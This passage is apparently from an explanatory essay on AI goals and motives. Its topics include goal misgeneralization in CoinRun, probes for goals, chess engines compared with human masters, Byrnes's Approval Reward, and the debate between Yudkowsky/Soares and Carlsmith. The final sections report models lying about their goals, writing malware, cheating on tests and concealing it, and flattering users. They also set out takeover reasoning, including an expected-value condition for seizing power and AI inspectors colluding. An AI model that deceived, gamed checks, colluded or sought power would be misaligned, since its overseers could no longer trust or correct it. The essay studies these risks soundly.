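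More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin only within the rightmost fifth of the level coped with a coin anywhere in it. The same kind of network thus acquired different goals from slightly different training.

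CoinRun supports one half of Bostrom's picture, because the agent kept its skill while pursuing the wrong goal. But it casts doubt on the claim that simple goals are easy to install. "Get the coin" is a very simple goal, and a perfectly accurate reward still produced a different one. Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people mostly care about things such as food and love.

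The agent also had no single component that contained its goal. Like Dreamer, it had an actor and a critic, and neither tracked the coin. The critic gave high values to positions near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no detectable difference. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor kept moving the agent right and through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall.

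### Looking for goals inside networks

In the five-square program, anyone can edit the line that places the reward. A trained network often has no equivalent. Dreamer has a component that predicts reward, but during play the actor selects actions without using it, so altering that component in a finished agent would not change the agent's actions until the actor had trained further.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can measure goals objectively. A mouse that heads for some cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its route may be the same in each case. They think looking inside a network has the same problem, because researchers still have to say which of several similar goals they have found. But researchers do not always have to distinguish between such similar goals. Moving the coin was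 enough to show that the CoinRun agent was not after the coin.

Studies from 2026 have had more success with goals given to a system as instructions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to guide a character through a grid to a goal square. They trained probes, small programs that read a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the character's position and the goal, as well as some planned moves. Behaviour alone would have been harder to interpret. When one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs, which might suggest an interest in keys, or only that keys usually matter in games. However, probes can detect information that the network never uses.

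A stronger test is to change the internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) did this with a model that controls robots. Shifting the activity of an early layer in a single direction steered the robot to the intended goal in 113 of 150 trials, compared with 6 for a random direction. The researchers had found no effect in two later layers, which suggests that the model reads its instruction early on.

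In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a language model writing programs in several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting its items. They found that information about the next step was carried by 122 of the model's attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. The researchers could usually get a correct description of the step from these heads' activity before the model began writing it. When they copied the activity from a task in one programming language into a task in another, the model carried out the first task's operation in the second language in up to 96% of cases.

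This goal was also spread across many parts of the model. Cutting the 122 heads off from the instructions hardly affected performance, because other heads took over, but cutting off 250 reduced it sharply. The model repeatedly looked up the task in the prompt and compared it with the code written so far, and did not seem to hold the goal in memory from one word to the next. When the researchers changed the information the 250 heads drew from the task description, the model switched to the substituted step about 94% of the time.

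Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that this counts as having a goal if an agent may retrieve its goal whenever it needs it, as some theories of human thinking propose, but not if a goal must be a single state that persists until the job is done. All three studies concern tasks that someone had just given the system, which are more like the shopper's plan for supper than like hunger. The studies show that researchers can locate and alter such goals, but they are little help in finding lasting goals that a network may have acquired during training.

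### Would a more intelligent mind have better goals?

Some philosophers think that intelligence restricts an agent's goals. Suppose there are objective moral facts, a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, and anyone who fully grasps them is motivated to act on them. Then a superintelligence could not be indifferent to morality. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom considers possible.

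Bostrom answers that a mind could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability a full grasp of morality requires. This protects the thesis, but only by using "intelligence" in a narrower sense than ordinary speech often does. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how this narrow sense is used in the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. On their account, the argument has two premises, that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the premises can't be combined because the first requires general intelligence, while the second is about skill in choosing means. A mind with general intelligence could also ask whether its goals were worth having.

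A superintelligence could question its own goal, but it would need some standard to judge it by. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an agent will usually judge a change of goal by the goal it already has. If you want your football team to win, you have a reason not to become someone who would join the other side. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence with a harmful goal would usually keep it, even if it understood morality very well.

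A moral realist can reply that Dung treats a change of goal as a decision, whereas moral insight might change what an agent wants even if the agent wouldn't have chosen that change. They therefore disagree about whether understanding a fact can create a motive that doesn't depend on what the agent already wants. A language model that writes a good essay on why cruelty is wrong doesn't settle this, because it may have learned to write such essays without the conclusion influencing what it does.

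## Chess: one goal, many architectures

DreamerV3 used one learning method for many goals. Chess allows the opposite comparison, because people and several very different machines all try to win the same game. It also has a common measure of strength, the Elo rating. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Ratings earned in different groups of players are not directly comparable.

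### A human master

*Thought and Choice in Chess* (De Groot, 1978) describes sessions held between 1938 and 1943 in which players thought aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position from a real game. Masters considered about as many possibilities and looked about as far ahead as weaker players, but they turned to the good moves sooner.

In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players. The masters mentioned an average of 58 positions in about 11 minutes, or roughly five a minute. They considered an average of 3.2 possible first moves, compared with 6.5 for good club players, and looked 5 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one side). The weakest group mentioned 34 positions and looked 2.9 plies ahead. Only the differences in the number of first moves and in depth were statistically reliable.

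Other studies disagree about whether stronger players search more than weaker ones. Pertti Saariluoma found in 1990 that the strongest players examined fewer positions than ordinary masters, 23 against 52. Campitelli and Gobet used more complex positions and found that stronger players searched much more than weaker ones. *Expertise in complex decision making* (Connors, Burns and Campitelli, 2011) found that grandmasters search faster than weaker players, but concluded that de Groot was broadly right. All these numbers are tiny compared with a computer's, though they include only the positions players mentioned aloud.

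The masters' main advantage seems to be what they recognise. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) gave a master, a good club player and a beginner five seconds to look at each position of about 25 pieces, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. On average, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

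Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. A short-term memory with room for about five chunks can hold more than 20 pieces if each chunk contains four or five. With more data, researchers later found that experts have a slight advantage even on random boards, which the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* attributes to small familiar patterns that occur by chance. The master and the beginner thus seem to share an architecture, including its memory limit, but they differ in the content that the master acquired over years of practice.

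### Deep Blue

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the computer's speed as 200 million positions per second. A human master examining five positions a minute without a break would need 76 years to examine as many as Deep Blue did in one second.

Programs of this kind have two main parts, an evaluation function and a search (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The evaluation function scores a position using features that people chose, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The search works out which positions the program can reach if the opponent also plays well.

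For example, suppose the opponent can answer move A with positions the program scores as +3 or −1 for itself, and move B with positions it scores as +1 or +0.5. The opponent will choose the worse one for the program, so A is worth −1 and B is worth +0.5. The program plays B. If it examined B first, it can abandon A as soon as it finds the −1, because no other reply by the opponent could make A better than B. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets a program search much further ahead in the same time.

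### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game as a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). AlphaZero simulates many possible continuations, at each step favouring moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, and have seldom been tried. It then plays a move it explored often.

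AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Training reduces the error (z − v)², where z is the result of a game and v is the network's estimate of that result. For example, if the estimate is 0.2 and the game is lost (z = −1), the error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. Training also moves the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search explored most, so the next search starts with better candidate moves.

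AlphaZero trained for about nine hours to play chess, using thousands of specialised processors (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a traditional engine that had won the 2016 computer championship. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, scoring 57% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

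### A transformer that does not search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could play chess well without explicit search. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one computer about 8,864 days.

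The largest transformer, with 270 million adjustable numbers, learned to predict these estimates. To choose a move, it scores each legal move once, typically about 30 of them, and plays the highest-scoring one. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it was not simply remembering them.

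The transformer still depends on search, because Stockfish searched to produce its training data. It may also do something like looking ahead internally. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, contains information about the best move two turns later and partly relies on it. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer Leela network that also plays at grandmaster level without search. That network won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

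| Player | Source of chess knowledge | Positions examined | How it chooses a move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human master | Years of study and play | About 5 a minute | Recognises promising moves and checks a few |
| Deep Blue | Features and weights chosen by people | 200 million a second | Searches widely and scores the resulting positions |
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | 60,000 a second | Searches the lines its network suggests |
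| Transformer | Stockfish's estimates | About 30 moves, each scored once | Plays the move with the highest predicted score |

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament that shows how much search contributes. AlphaZero was rated 2470 when it could run 400 simulations per move, but only 1777 when it simply played its network's most likely move. By the Elo formula, the version with search should score about 98% against the version without it. The transformer was rated 2299, and the best version of Stockfish 2935.

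The strongest engine today is Stockfish 19, from September 2026. It still searches much as Deep Blue did, but a small neural network now evaluates the positions. The developers trained this network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network (Stockfish, 2026).

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in his book *Vision* (1982) that we can describe any information-processing system at three levels:

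- **Computational:** what the system computes, and why.
- **Algorithmic:** how it represents information and what steps it takes.
- **Implementational:** which physical parts carry out those steps.

All four players take a position and choose a move that is likely to win, so they are the same at the computational level. They differ at the algorithmic level, as the table shows. At the implementational level, the human uses neurons and the others use various kinds of chip. The levels are partly independent. For example, the transformer would choose the same moves on a different chip.

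Functional architecture mostly belongs to the algorithmic level. The computational level is usually enough to predict that any of the four players will capture an undefended queen when they can. To predict how long they will take, or which positions will confuse them, we also need to know how they work.

### Is it the same function?

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the possibility of such differences to argue against the theory that each mental state is a particular kind of brain state. According to his multiple realizability argument, if pain were one kind of brain state, every creature in pain would have to be in it, including an octopus, whose nervous system is very different from ours. Putnam thought it more plausible that pain is a functional state, which we identify by its causes and effects.

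In 1974, Jerry Fodor extended the argument to sciences in general. People can pay with coins, banknotes or cheques, which have no interesting physical property in common, yet economists can state general truths about payments. Psychologists might likewise find laws that hold for creatures with very different insides.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that the argument uses a broad description of pain, which fits both people and octopuses, but a detailed description of brains, which doesn't fit both. If pain and brains were described at the same level of detail, the brains may match too, or the pains may differ. Bechtel and Mundale added that neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying monkeys, which works because the brains that perform this function are similar in both species.

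Their objection also applies to the claim that the four chess players share a goal. All of them try to win, but their goals have less in common the more closely we describe them. AlphaZero's training rewarded wins and draws regardless of how long they took, while the transformer's training rewarded agreement with Stockfish. A human master may also want to avoid embarrassment or finish early.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that two systems are multiple realizations of a function only if the differences between their parts affect how they perform it. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour pull corks the same way, so they don't qualify. A corkscrew with a lever and one that pumps air into the bottle are a better example. By this standard, moving Deep Blue to faster chips would not count, but Deep Blue and the transformer seem to realize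 the same function differently, because only Deep Blue works through the opponent's possible replies.

Defenders of Putnam and Fodor can reply that a broad description is justified if it supports predictions that finer ones would miss. The Elo formula, for example, predicts results without any information about how the players work. But it does not work perfectly across different kinds of player. The same transformer was rated 2895 against people and only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the transformer's tactical mistakes more severely. If they do, even predicting who will win depends partly on how the players work.

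Chess therefore shows that one task can have several quite different solutions. It is weaker evidence about pain or hunger, because it is much easier to test whether a program plays good chess than to test whether it has the same mental state as a person.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Different designs may still become more alike as they learn the same task. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021; journal version 2022) tested this by looking for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero suits the test because it was trained without human games.

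The researchers took many concepts that chess players use, from simple ones such as a passed pawn (a pawn with no enemy pawns in its way) to complex ones such as king safety. They trained probes to predict each concept from the activity at every stage of the network, and repeated this for versions saved throughout training. The predictions were often incomplete, but many concepts were easier to predict from this activity than from the raw description of the board, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant to them.

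AlphaZero's evaluations at first depended mainly on material, the total value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way. Silver and colleagues had reported that AlphaZero also discovered for itself the 12 openings that people play most often. But human players gradually adopted a wider range of openings, whereas AlphaZero began with random moves and narrowed its choices.

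These results suggest that chess favors certain concepts. A player with an extra queen usually wins, so tracking material helps a network predict results. We should expect less convergence on tasks without such a clear measure of success. The probes may have picked up information that AlphaZero never uses, and they could find only concepts that people already have.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

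Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. Their study appeared in a journal in 2025. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected, and searched for a pattern of network activity that distinguished them. In simplified form, they found the vector v that makes

|v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, with v · preferred ≥ v · rejected

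at each step of the two lines. Here "preferred" and "rejected" stand for the network's activity in the corresponding positions. Keeping the sum small favours a simple pattern that involves few parts of the network.

They then kept a concept only if it contained information missing from an analysis of human games and if another AI system without the concept could learn it from examples. The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. The grandmasters first tried some puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying the examples.

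In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side of the board by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the queen's side. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas belong in which kinds of position, while AlphaZero has no such habits.

This is encouraging evidence that a very different system can have knowledge that people can learn. But four players are a small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. Even if the players learned the concepts, they may represent them differently from AlphaZero.

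### Mistakes that reveal the design

Newell and colleagues proposed studying the human architecture through its errors, and the same approach works for chess programs. A simple evaluation function can be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If a queen worth nine pawns has just captured a defended rook worth five, the program appears to be five pawns ahead, but it will be four behind after the opponent recaptures. Programs such as Stockfish therefore follow captures to the end before evaluating the position. The master in Chase and Simon's experiment also complained that such positions made no sense. Two players can therefore share a weakness because of the task, even if they work differently.

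A more distinctive weakness, observed by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, is that traditional engines can "drift" when they cannot calculate a solution to a position. In a fortress, for example, the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side cannot break through, but a program may search many moves ahead without detecting this. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that a Leela transformer recognised a fortress and found the only move that saved the game.

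Learned judgment has its own problems. Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues found in 2022 that adding one or two stones to a Go board could make programs similar to AlphaZero choose moves that even a beginner would see were bad. The added stones made no real difference to the position, so a person would have ignored them.

The errors of the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained are the easiest to trace to its design. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but this transformer receives only the current board, so it can't detect repetitions. It can also fail to finish a game that it is winning, because its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five. It might begin one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually draw or even lose. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose among the transformer's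 best moves in such positions, although few human players as strong as the transformer would need help to win them.

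## The map of possible minds: should AI motives be expected to be alien?

Chess programs play chess by quite different means than people do, and an AI might also want quite different things. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, this is possible in principle, but anyone dealing with an actual AI needs to know which motives are likely. Yudkowsky has long argued that we should not assume human motives, and his argument starts from an imaginary map of all possible minds.

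### One small dot

The idea of such a map is older. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and AI researcher, proposed exploring the many designs and mental skills of animals and machines instead of drawing a single line between things with minds and things without. He later stressed that we also have to study the demands that different ways of life make on a mind. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Yampolskiy treated every mind as software and concluded that there are infinitely many.

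Yudkowsky's argument, in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), has four steps:

1. All humans share one brain architecture, because they belong to a single sexually reproducing species. On the map, they fit into one small dot.
2. "Artificial intelligence" is a name for almost everything outside the dot, rather like a word for everything that isn't a duck. Two AIs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, whose cells at least contain the same molecular machine, ATP synthase.
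3. A claim that all AIs have some trait is therefore very likely to have exceptions, while a claim that at least one possible AI has it is very likely to be true.
4. To predict what a particular AI will do, we have to reason from how that AI works. If we expect it to have a human trait, we need a reason that applies to it.

The genetic argument supports the claim about humans, at least for complex mechanisms. Yudkowsky argues that claims about all minds are easy to refute. Even among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, there are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion possibilities, and one exception would make a claim about all of them false.

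In the comments, Phil Goetz agreed that the space is very large but objected to the petunia example. All life on earth uses much the same building blocks, but those blocks can produce very different things. *Hamlet* and an English menu may both contain the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like the menu than like a Russian novel. Another commenter asked where cats would go, since they share many brain structures with us. Neither dispute has a definite answer, because the map has no scale and how close two minds are depends on which features we compare.

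### A large space does not make a difference likely

The number of possible minds is also no evidence of which ones a training process will produce. Suppose a mind's design consisted of 30 yes-or-no choices, allowing 2³⁰ designs, or just over a billion. If kindness requires ten of the choices to go a particular way, only one design in 1,024 is kind, and a design picked at random would probably be unkind.

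But developers don't pick at random. If their training gets each of the ten choices right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a kind AI is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Adding a thousand irrelevant choices would make the space vastly larger but leave the chance at 90%. If training got each relevant choice right only half the time, the chance would fall to one in 1,024 again. The chance therefore depends on how reliable the training is, and we can't learn that from the map.

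Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a short restatement of the argument, accepts that we can still ask which properties most designs would have. Yudkowsky himself drew a modest conclusion in 2008, warning equally against saying that all minds do something and saying that none do. So forecasters need to give reasons for expecting an AI to have strange motives, just as they would for expecting it to be vengeful or kind.

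The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses Deep Blue to show what such an explanation involves. In 1996 an early version of the program sacrificed a pawn in a way that Kasparov found wonderful and extremely human. A rising human player who lost the desire to win would play much worse, but Deep Blue played well without ever having that desire because it found good moves by searching. We know this because engineers wrote the program and understood how it worked. Nobody understands a trained neural network nearly as well, so people who want to predict its motives usually start from how it was trained.

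### What developers select for

In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares the pressures that shape animals with those that shape language models. Natural selection favoured animals that survived and reproduced in a dangerous world. They have strong drives for power and status, and they feel fear, anger and disgust. Social animals also devote much of their brains to friends, rivals and coalitions.

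Language models face different pressures, chiefly to imitate human text. Karpathy thinks reinforcement learning then gives them an urge to guess what the task is and collect the reward. Companies also test versions of a model on many users and favour the ones people use most, which encourages flattery. Karpathy calls this "commercial evolution".

The comparison may also explain why the models' abilities are so uneven. An animal faces many different tasks, and failure at any of them can be fatal, so selection favours all-round competence. A model isn't under the same pressure, because a mistake such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry" (Karpathy's example) isn't fatal.

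Karpathy's essay is a sketch, and listing the pressures on a model cannot establish that it has an "urge" to do anything. In CoinRun, for example, the reward favoured reaching the coin, but the agent learned to run to the right. Still, the comparison gives us specific reasons to doubt that a language model has some human traits, since nothing in its training corresponds to hunger or competition for a mate. It also gives us a reason to expect other human traits, because imitating people is the largest part of that training.

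Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another page on their book's website. They argue that predicting many individuals requires different machinery from being one of them. A doctor can predict what an alcoholic will say next without wanting a drink. This is a good reason not to infer motives from imitation alone. But a model's machinery for predicting people might also come to guide its own actions, particularly if post-training selects one human-like character for it to play.

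### Approval Reward

Karpathy's flattering model seeks approval, in a sense, and so do people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks people seek it in an unusual way, and that this explains much of the disagreement about what AI will be like.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025), Byrnes expects powerful AIs to pursue their goals ruthlessly and seek power to achieve them. Most people don't behave like that, even though they are intelligent too. He attributes this to an innate source of reward in the human brain, which he calls Approval Reward.

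On this account, the brain has something like the reward function of a reinforcement learner. This function makes pain bad and food good when we are hungry, and it has dozens of other components, including Approval Reward. When you and a friend are talking and paying attention to each other, your brain produces a reward if she seems pleased and a penalty if she seems displeased. You therefore come to want her to like you and what you are doing. The same signals then occur in similar situations, including when she is absent and you only imagine what she would think. Byrnes suggests that this probably happens thousands of times a day.

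For example, our shopper may notice at home that the self-checkout missed a bottle of wine. If they go back and pay, they may feel proud even though nobody would have known. If a robot shopper instead received a reward whenever a guard saw it pay, Byrnes would expect it to learn to want the guard to see it paying. That desire would give it no reason to go back and pay for the wine. Approval Reward differs because it responds to a person's thoughts as well as to what other people can observe.

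This also gives people preferences about their own desires. Someone may dislike homework but want to like it, because the people they admire would respect that. Byrnes thinks most of the desires people endorse on reflection come from Approval Reward, while other innate rewards mostly produce what we call urges.

### Intuitions that may not apply to AI

Byrnes traces six intuitions to Approval Reward. One is that it is normal and often good for a person's goals to change. Like Dung, Byrnes expects an agent that cares only about curing cancer to keep that goal until cancer is cured. But if our endorsed desires are the ones that would impress our friends, and our friends admire open-mindedness, we have little reason to protect our present goals. Byrnes adds that the effect is not perfect, since someone who wants to impress a particular person next year has a reason to keep that goal until then.

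Another intuition concerns long-term plans. An 18-year-old who hopes to be a doctor in 15 years signs up for a chemistry class now. A reinforcement learner that discounts future rewards would struggle to do this. With DreamerV3's factor of 0.997 and one step per day, a reward 15 years away keeps

0.997^5,479 ≈ 0.00000007

of its value. A factor much closer to 1 would not solve the problem, because the student has never been a doctor and so has no past reward to learn from. Byrnes's answer is that the reward comes immediately, as pride in being someone who is going to be a doctor. Someone who saves for a car likewise enjoys telling friends about the plan, or imagining that they do.

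If Byrnes is right, people will be suspicious of anyone who follows a long-term plan that earns no approval now. His example is "earning to give", in which someone takes a highly paid job to donate the money. Many people assume that the donor really wants the salary and the status. An AI without Approval Reward could routinely follow such plans, and suspecting a hidden social motive would not help us understand it.

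Byrnes also thinks institutions work because of Approval Reward. He estimates that about 99% of people are motivated to follow norms for their own sake and to punish those who break them. If three inspectors each have a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of one another, all three will be corrupt in only one case in a million, so there will almost always be an honest one to expose the others. Byrnes expects future AIs to lack this motivation entirely. Three such AI inspectors would collude whenever all of them stood to gain, and adding a fourth wouldn't prevent this.

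### The evidence for Approval Reward

There is little direct evidence for the mechanism. Byrnes attributes it to a circuit centred on a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps to control hunger and other drives. He calls these groups hypothesized and accepts that nobody knows exactly how Approval Reward works in humans. His main argument for the mechanism is that it would explain a lot of everyday behaviour.

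This support is weaker than it seems, because an imagined audience can explain almost any plan. If someone saves in secret for years, we can always suppose they picture somebody who would be impressed. Ekman's display rules raised the same difficulty. Comparing people in whom the mechanism differs would be more informative. Byrnes thinks sociopaths have a very weak Approval Reward. When a reader asked why sociopaths often seek status anyway, he replied that the wish to dominate others comes mainly from a separate drive. That may be true, but a theory is hard to refute if its proponents can add a drive for each exception.

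If the mechanism exists, people could share it and still have very different values. It would make them want approval, but their community would determine what earns it. This would fit Boas's examples of conflicting moral codes.

### Three kinds of future AI

Whether an AI would have anything like Approval Reward depends on how developers build it. Byrnes distinguishes three cases:

- AI based on language models would imitate people, so it would show at least some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces, as current models do. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists think the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful.
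- AI based on reinforcement learning would have no Approval Reward unless programmers put it into the reward function. Nobody knows how to do that. It might also work differently in a machine, which does not grow up with a human body in a human society.
- Ideal utility maximizers, which always choose the action that best satisfies a fixed set of preferences, could not have it at all. As far as Byrnes can tell, the usual theory of such agents has no room for it.

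Byrnes takes no side on language models because he doesn't expect them to become generally intelligent. But the leading systems are language models further trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, so they combine features of the first two cases. In a reply to a reader, Byrnes argues that we should ask where an AI gets its abilities. He thinks imitation cannot take it far beyond what people already know, whereas AlphaZero surpassed people by searching for whatever wins. On this reasoning, the more of a language model's abilities come from reinforcement learning, the less its human habits should reassure us. However, training that adds a new skill may leave those habits in place.

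Even a successful copy of Approval Reward might not make an AI safe. One reader described replacing their imagined judge with a fictional character they chose, and then starting to feel proud of selfish acts. This is a single anecdote, but Byrnes also has strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in a very capable AI.

### From strange drives to catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares go further than the 2008 argument did. They expect AI motives to be alien, and they expect this to kill everyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, sets out their reasoning roughly as follows in a 2025 essay:

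1. If developers use anything like current methods, their AIs will have a complex tangle of strange drives that happen to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that is basically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over the world and reshape it into what it wants most.
4. So if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will take over and create a worthless world.

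The claim about strange drives rests on how developers make AI. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to growing a plant, because developers supply the conditions but don't design what grows. Training rewards behaviour and affects motives only indirectly. For example, natural selection favoured people who sought energy-rich food, but it did so by giving them a taste for sweetness. People now satisfy that taste with sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value. Soares pointed out on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the gap between what people liked and what was good for them was small until they could make junk food.

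*Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* adds evidence from existing models. An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware. By one user's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, apologised when caught, and then cheated again where it was harder to spot. ChatGPT encouraged some users' delusions, although it could explain, if asked, that this was harmful. The ChatGPT example is especially useful because it shows that a model can identify good behaviour and still not behave well.

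Other examples are less convincing as evidence of an alien mind. Cheating and flattery are familiar human failings. The page also mentions models that falsely reported hunger pangs or a holiday with an ex-wife, but we would expect such reports from a system that imitates human writing. Carlsmith observes that models that had misbehaved by late 2025 had mostly pursued goals people can recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful or surviving.

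Carlsmith also objects that people who treat bad behaviour as evidence of strange drives should treat good behaviour as evidence against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with strange drives would also seem friendly in typical cases, so only unusual ones can tell the two apart. Suppose a kind AI would pass 99% of unusual tests and a strange one 90%. A run of 20 passes is then

(0.99 / 0.90)²⁰ ≈ 6.7

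times as likely if the AI is kind. If the strange AI would also pass 99%, perhaps because it recognises tests, the same run tells us nothing. So good behaviour is some evidence of good motives, but how much depends on how often a strange AI would give itself away.

Whether strange drives would lead to a worthless world depends on how far the AI can go in pursuing them. An AI that learned to make people express happiness might discover, once it had enough power, that drugging them works best. Yudkowsky and Soares think almost none of the possible drives would be good for people under all circumstances. This has the same weakness as the argument from the size of the map, since training may favour the few drives that would be good. Yudkowsky and Soares need the argument about indirect training to show that it doesn't.

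They argue that such an AI would harm us even if it didn't hate anyone, just as people destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land. They also argue that we can expect the AI to win without knowing how. Nobody can predict which moves Stockfish will play against a human chess champion, but we can be confident that it will win.

### Would one ambitious drive be enough?

The argument also needs a reason why an AI would bother to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that is never fully satisfied, so more matter and energy would always be of some use to it. If an AI had 50 drives, each with an independent 5% chance of being open-ended in this way, the chance of at least one would be

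1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Carlsmith questions whether AIs will have so many separate drives, and denies that one open-ended drive is enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. The attempt might fail, and the AI might have other motives that count against it. In simplified form, an AI with a chance p of success will try only if

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss from failure + reluctance

Suppose the gain is 10, the loss from failure is 20 and the AI's reluctance is 3. With a 99% chance of success, the expected gain is 9.9 and the expected loss plus reluctance is 3.2, so the AI tries. With a 50% chance, the figures are 5 and 13, so it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of a superintelligence for which success is nearly certain. Carlsmith is more concerned with the AIs that come before it, whose options people can still restrict and which might help make their successors safe.

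### Can an AI with strange motives be safe?

Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that AIs will have strange motives, and thinks this should frighten us. But he argues that the book sets the wrong standard by assuming that an AI's values have to be exactly right. They would have to be if we wanted an AI to run the world indefinitely without correction, because small errors in its long-term goals would matter enormously once it pursued them as hard as it could. Developers can instead aim for what researchers call a "corrigible" AI, which follows instructions and rejects any option that involves resisting shutdown or seizing power.

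He compares this with programs that classify images. People can alter a photograph of a cat so that the program mislabels it but a person would not, which suggests that the program doesn't recognise cats as we do. Yet it may label new, unaltered photographs well enough for practical use. An AI with alien motives might likewise behave well in all the situations that matter.

One AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it meets. People's ideas of honesty also differ in unusual cases, and we don't conclude that all but one of them will lie to us when the stakes are high.

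Whether small differences matter depends partly on how the AI uses the concept. Recognising a cat is less demanding than producing the most cat-like image possible. An honest person rules out lies and chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest act available. They may refuse to lie now even if this will lead them to tell five lies later. Carlsmith hopes that AIs will rule out seizing power in the same way. He knows of arguments that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to disaster, but of no comparable argument about slightly wrong rules for rejecting actions.

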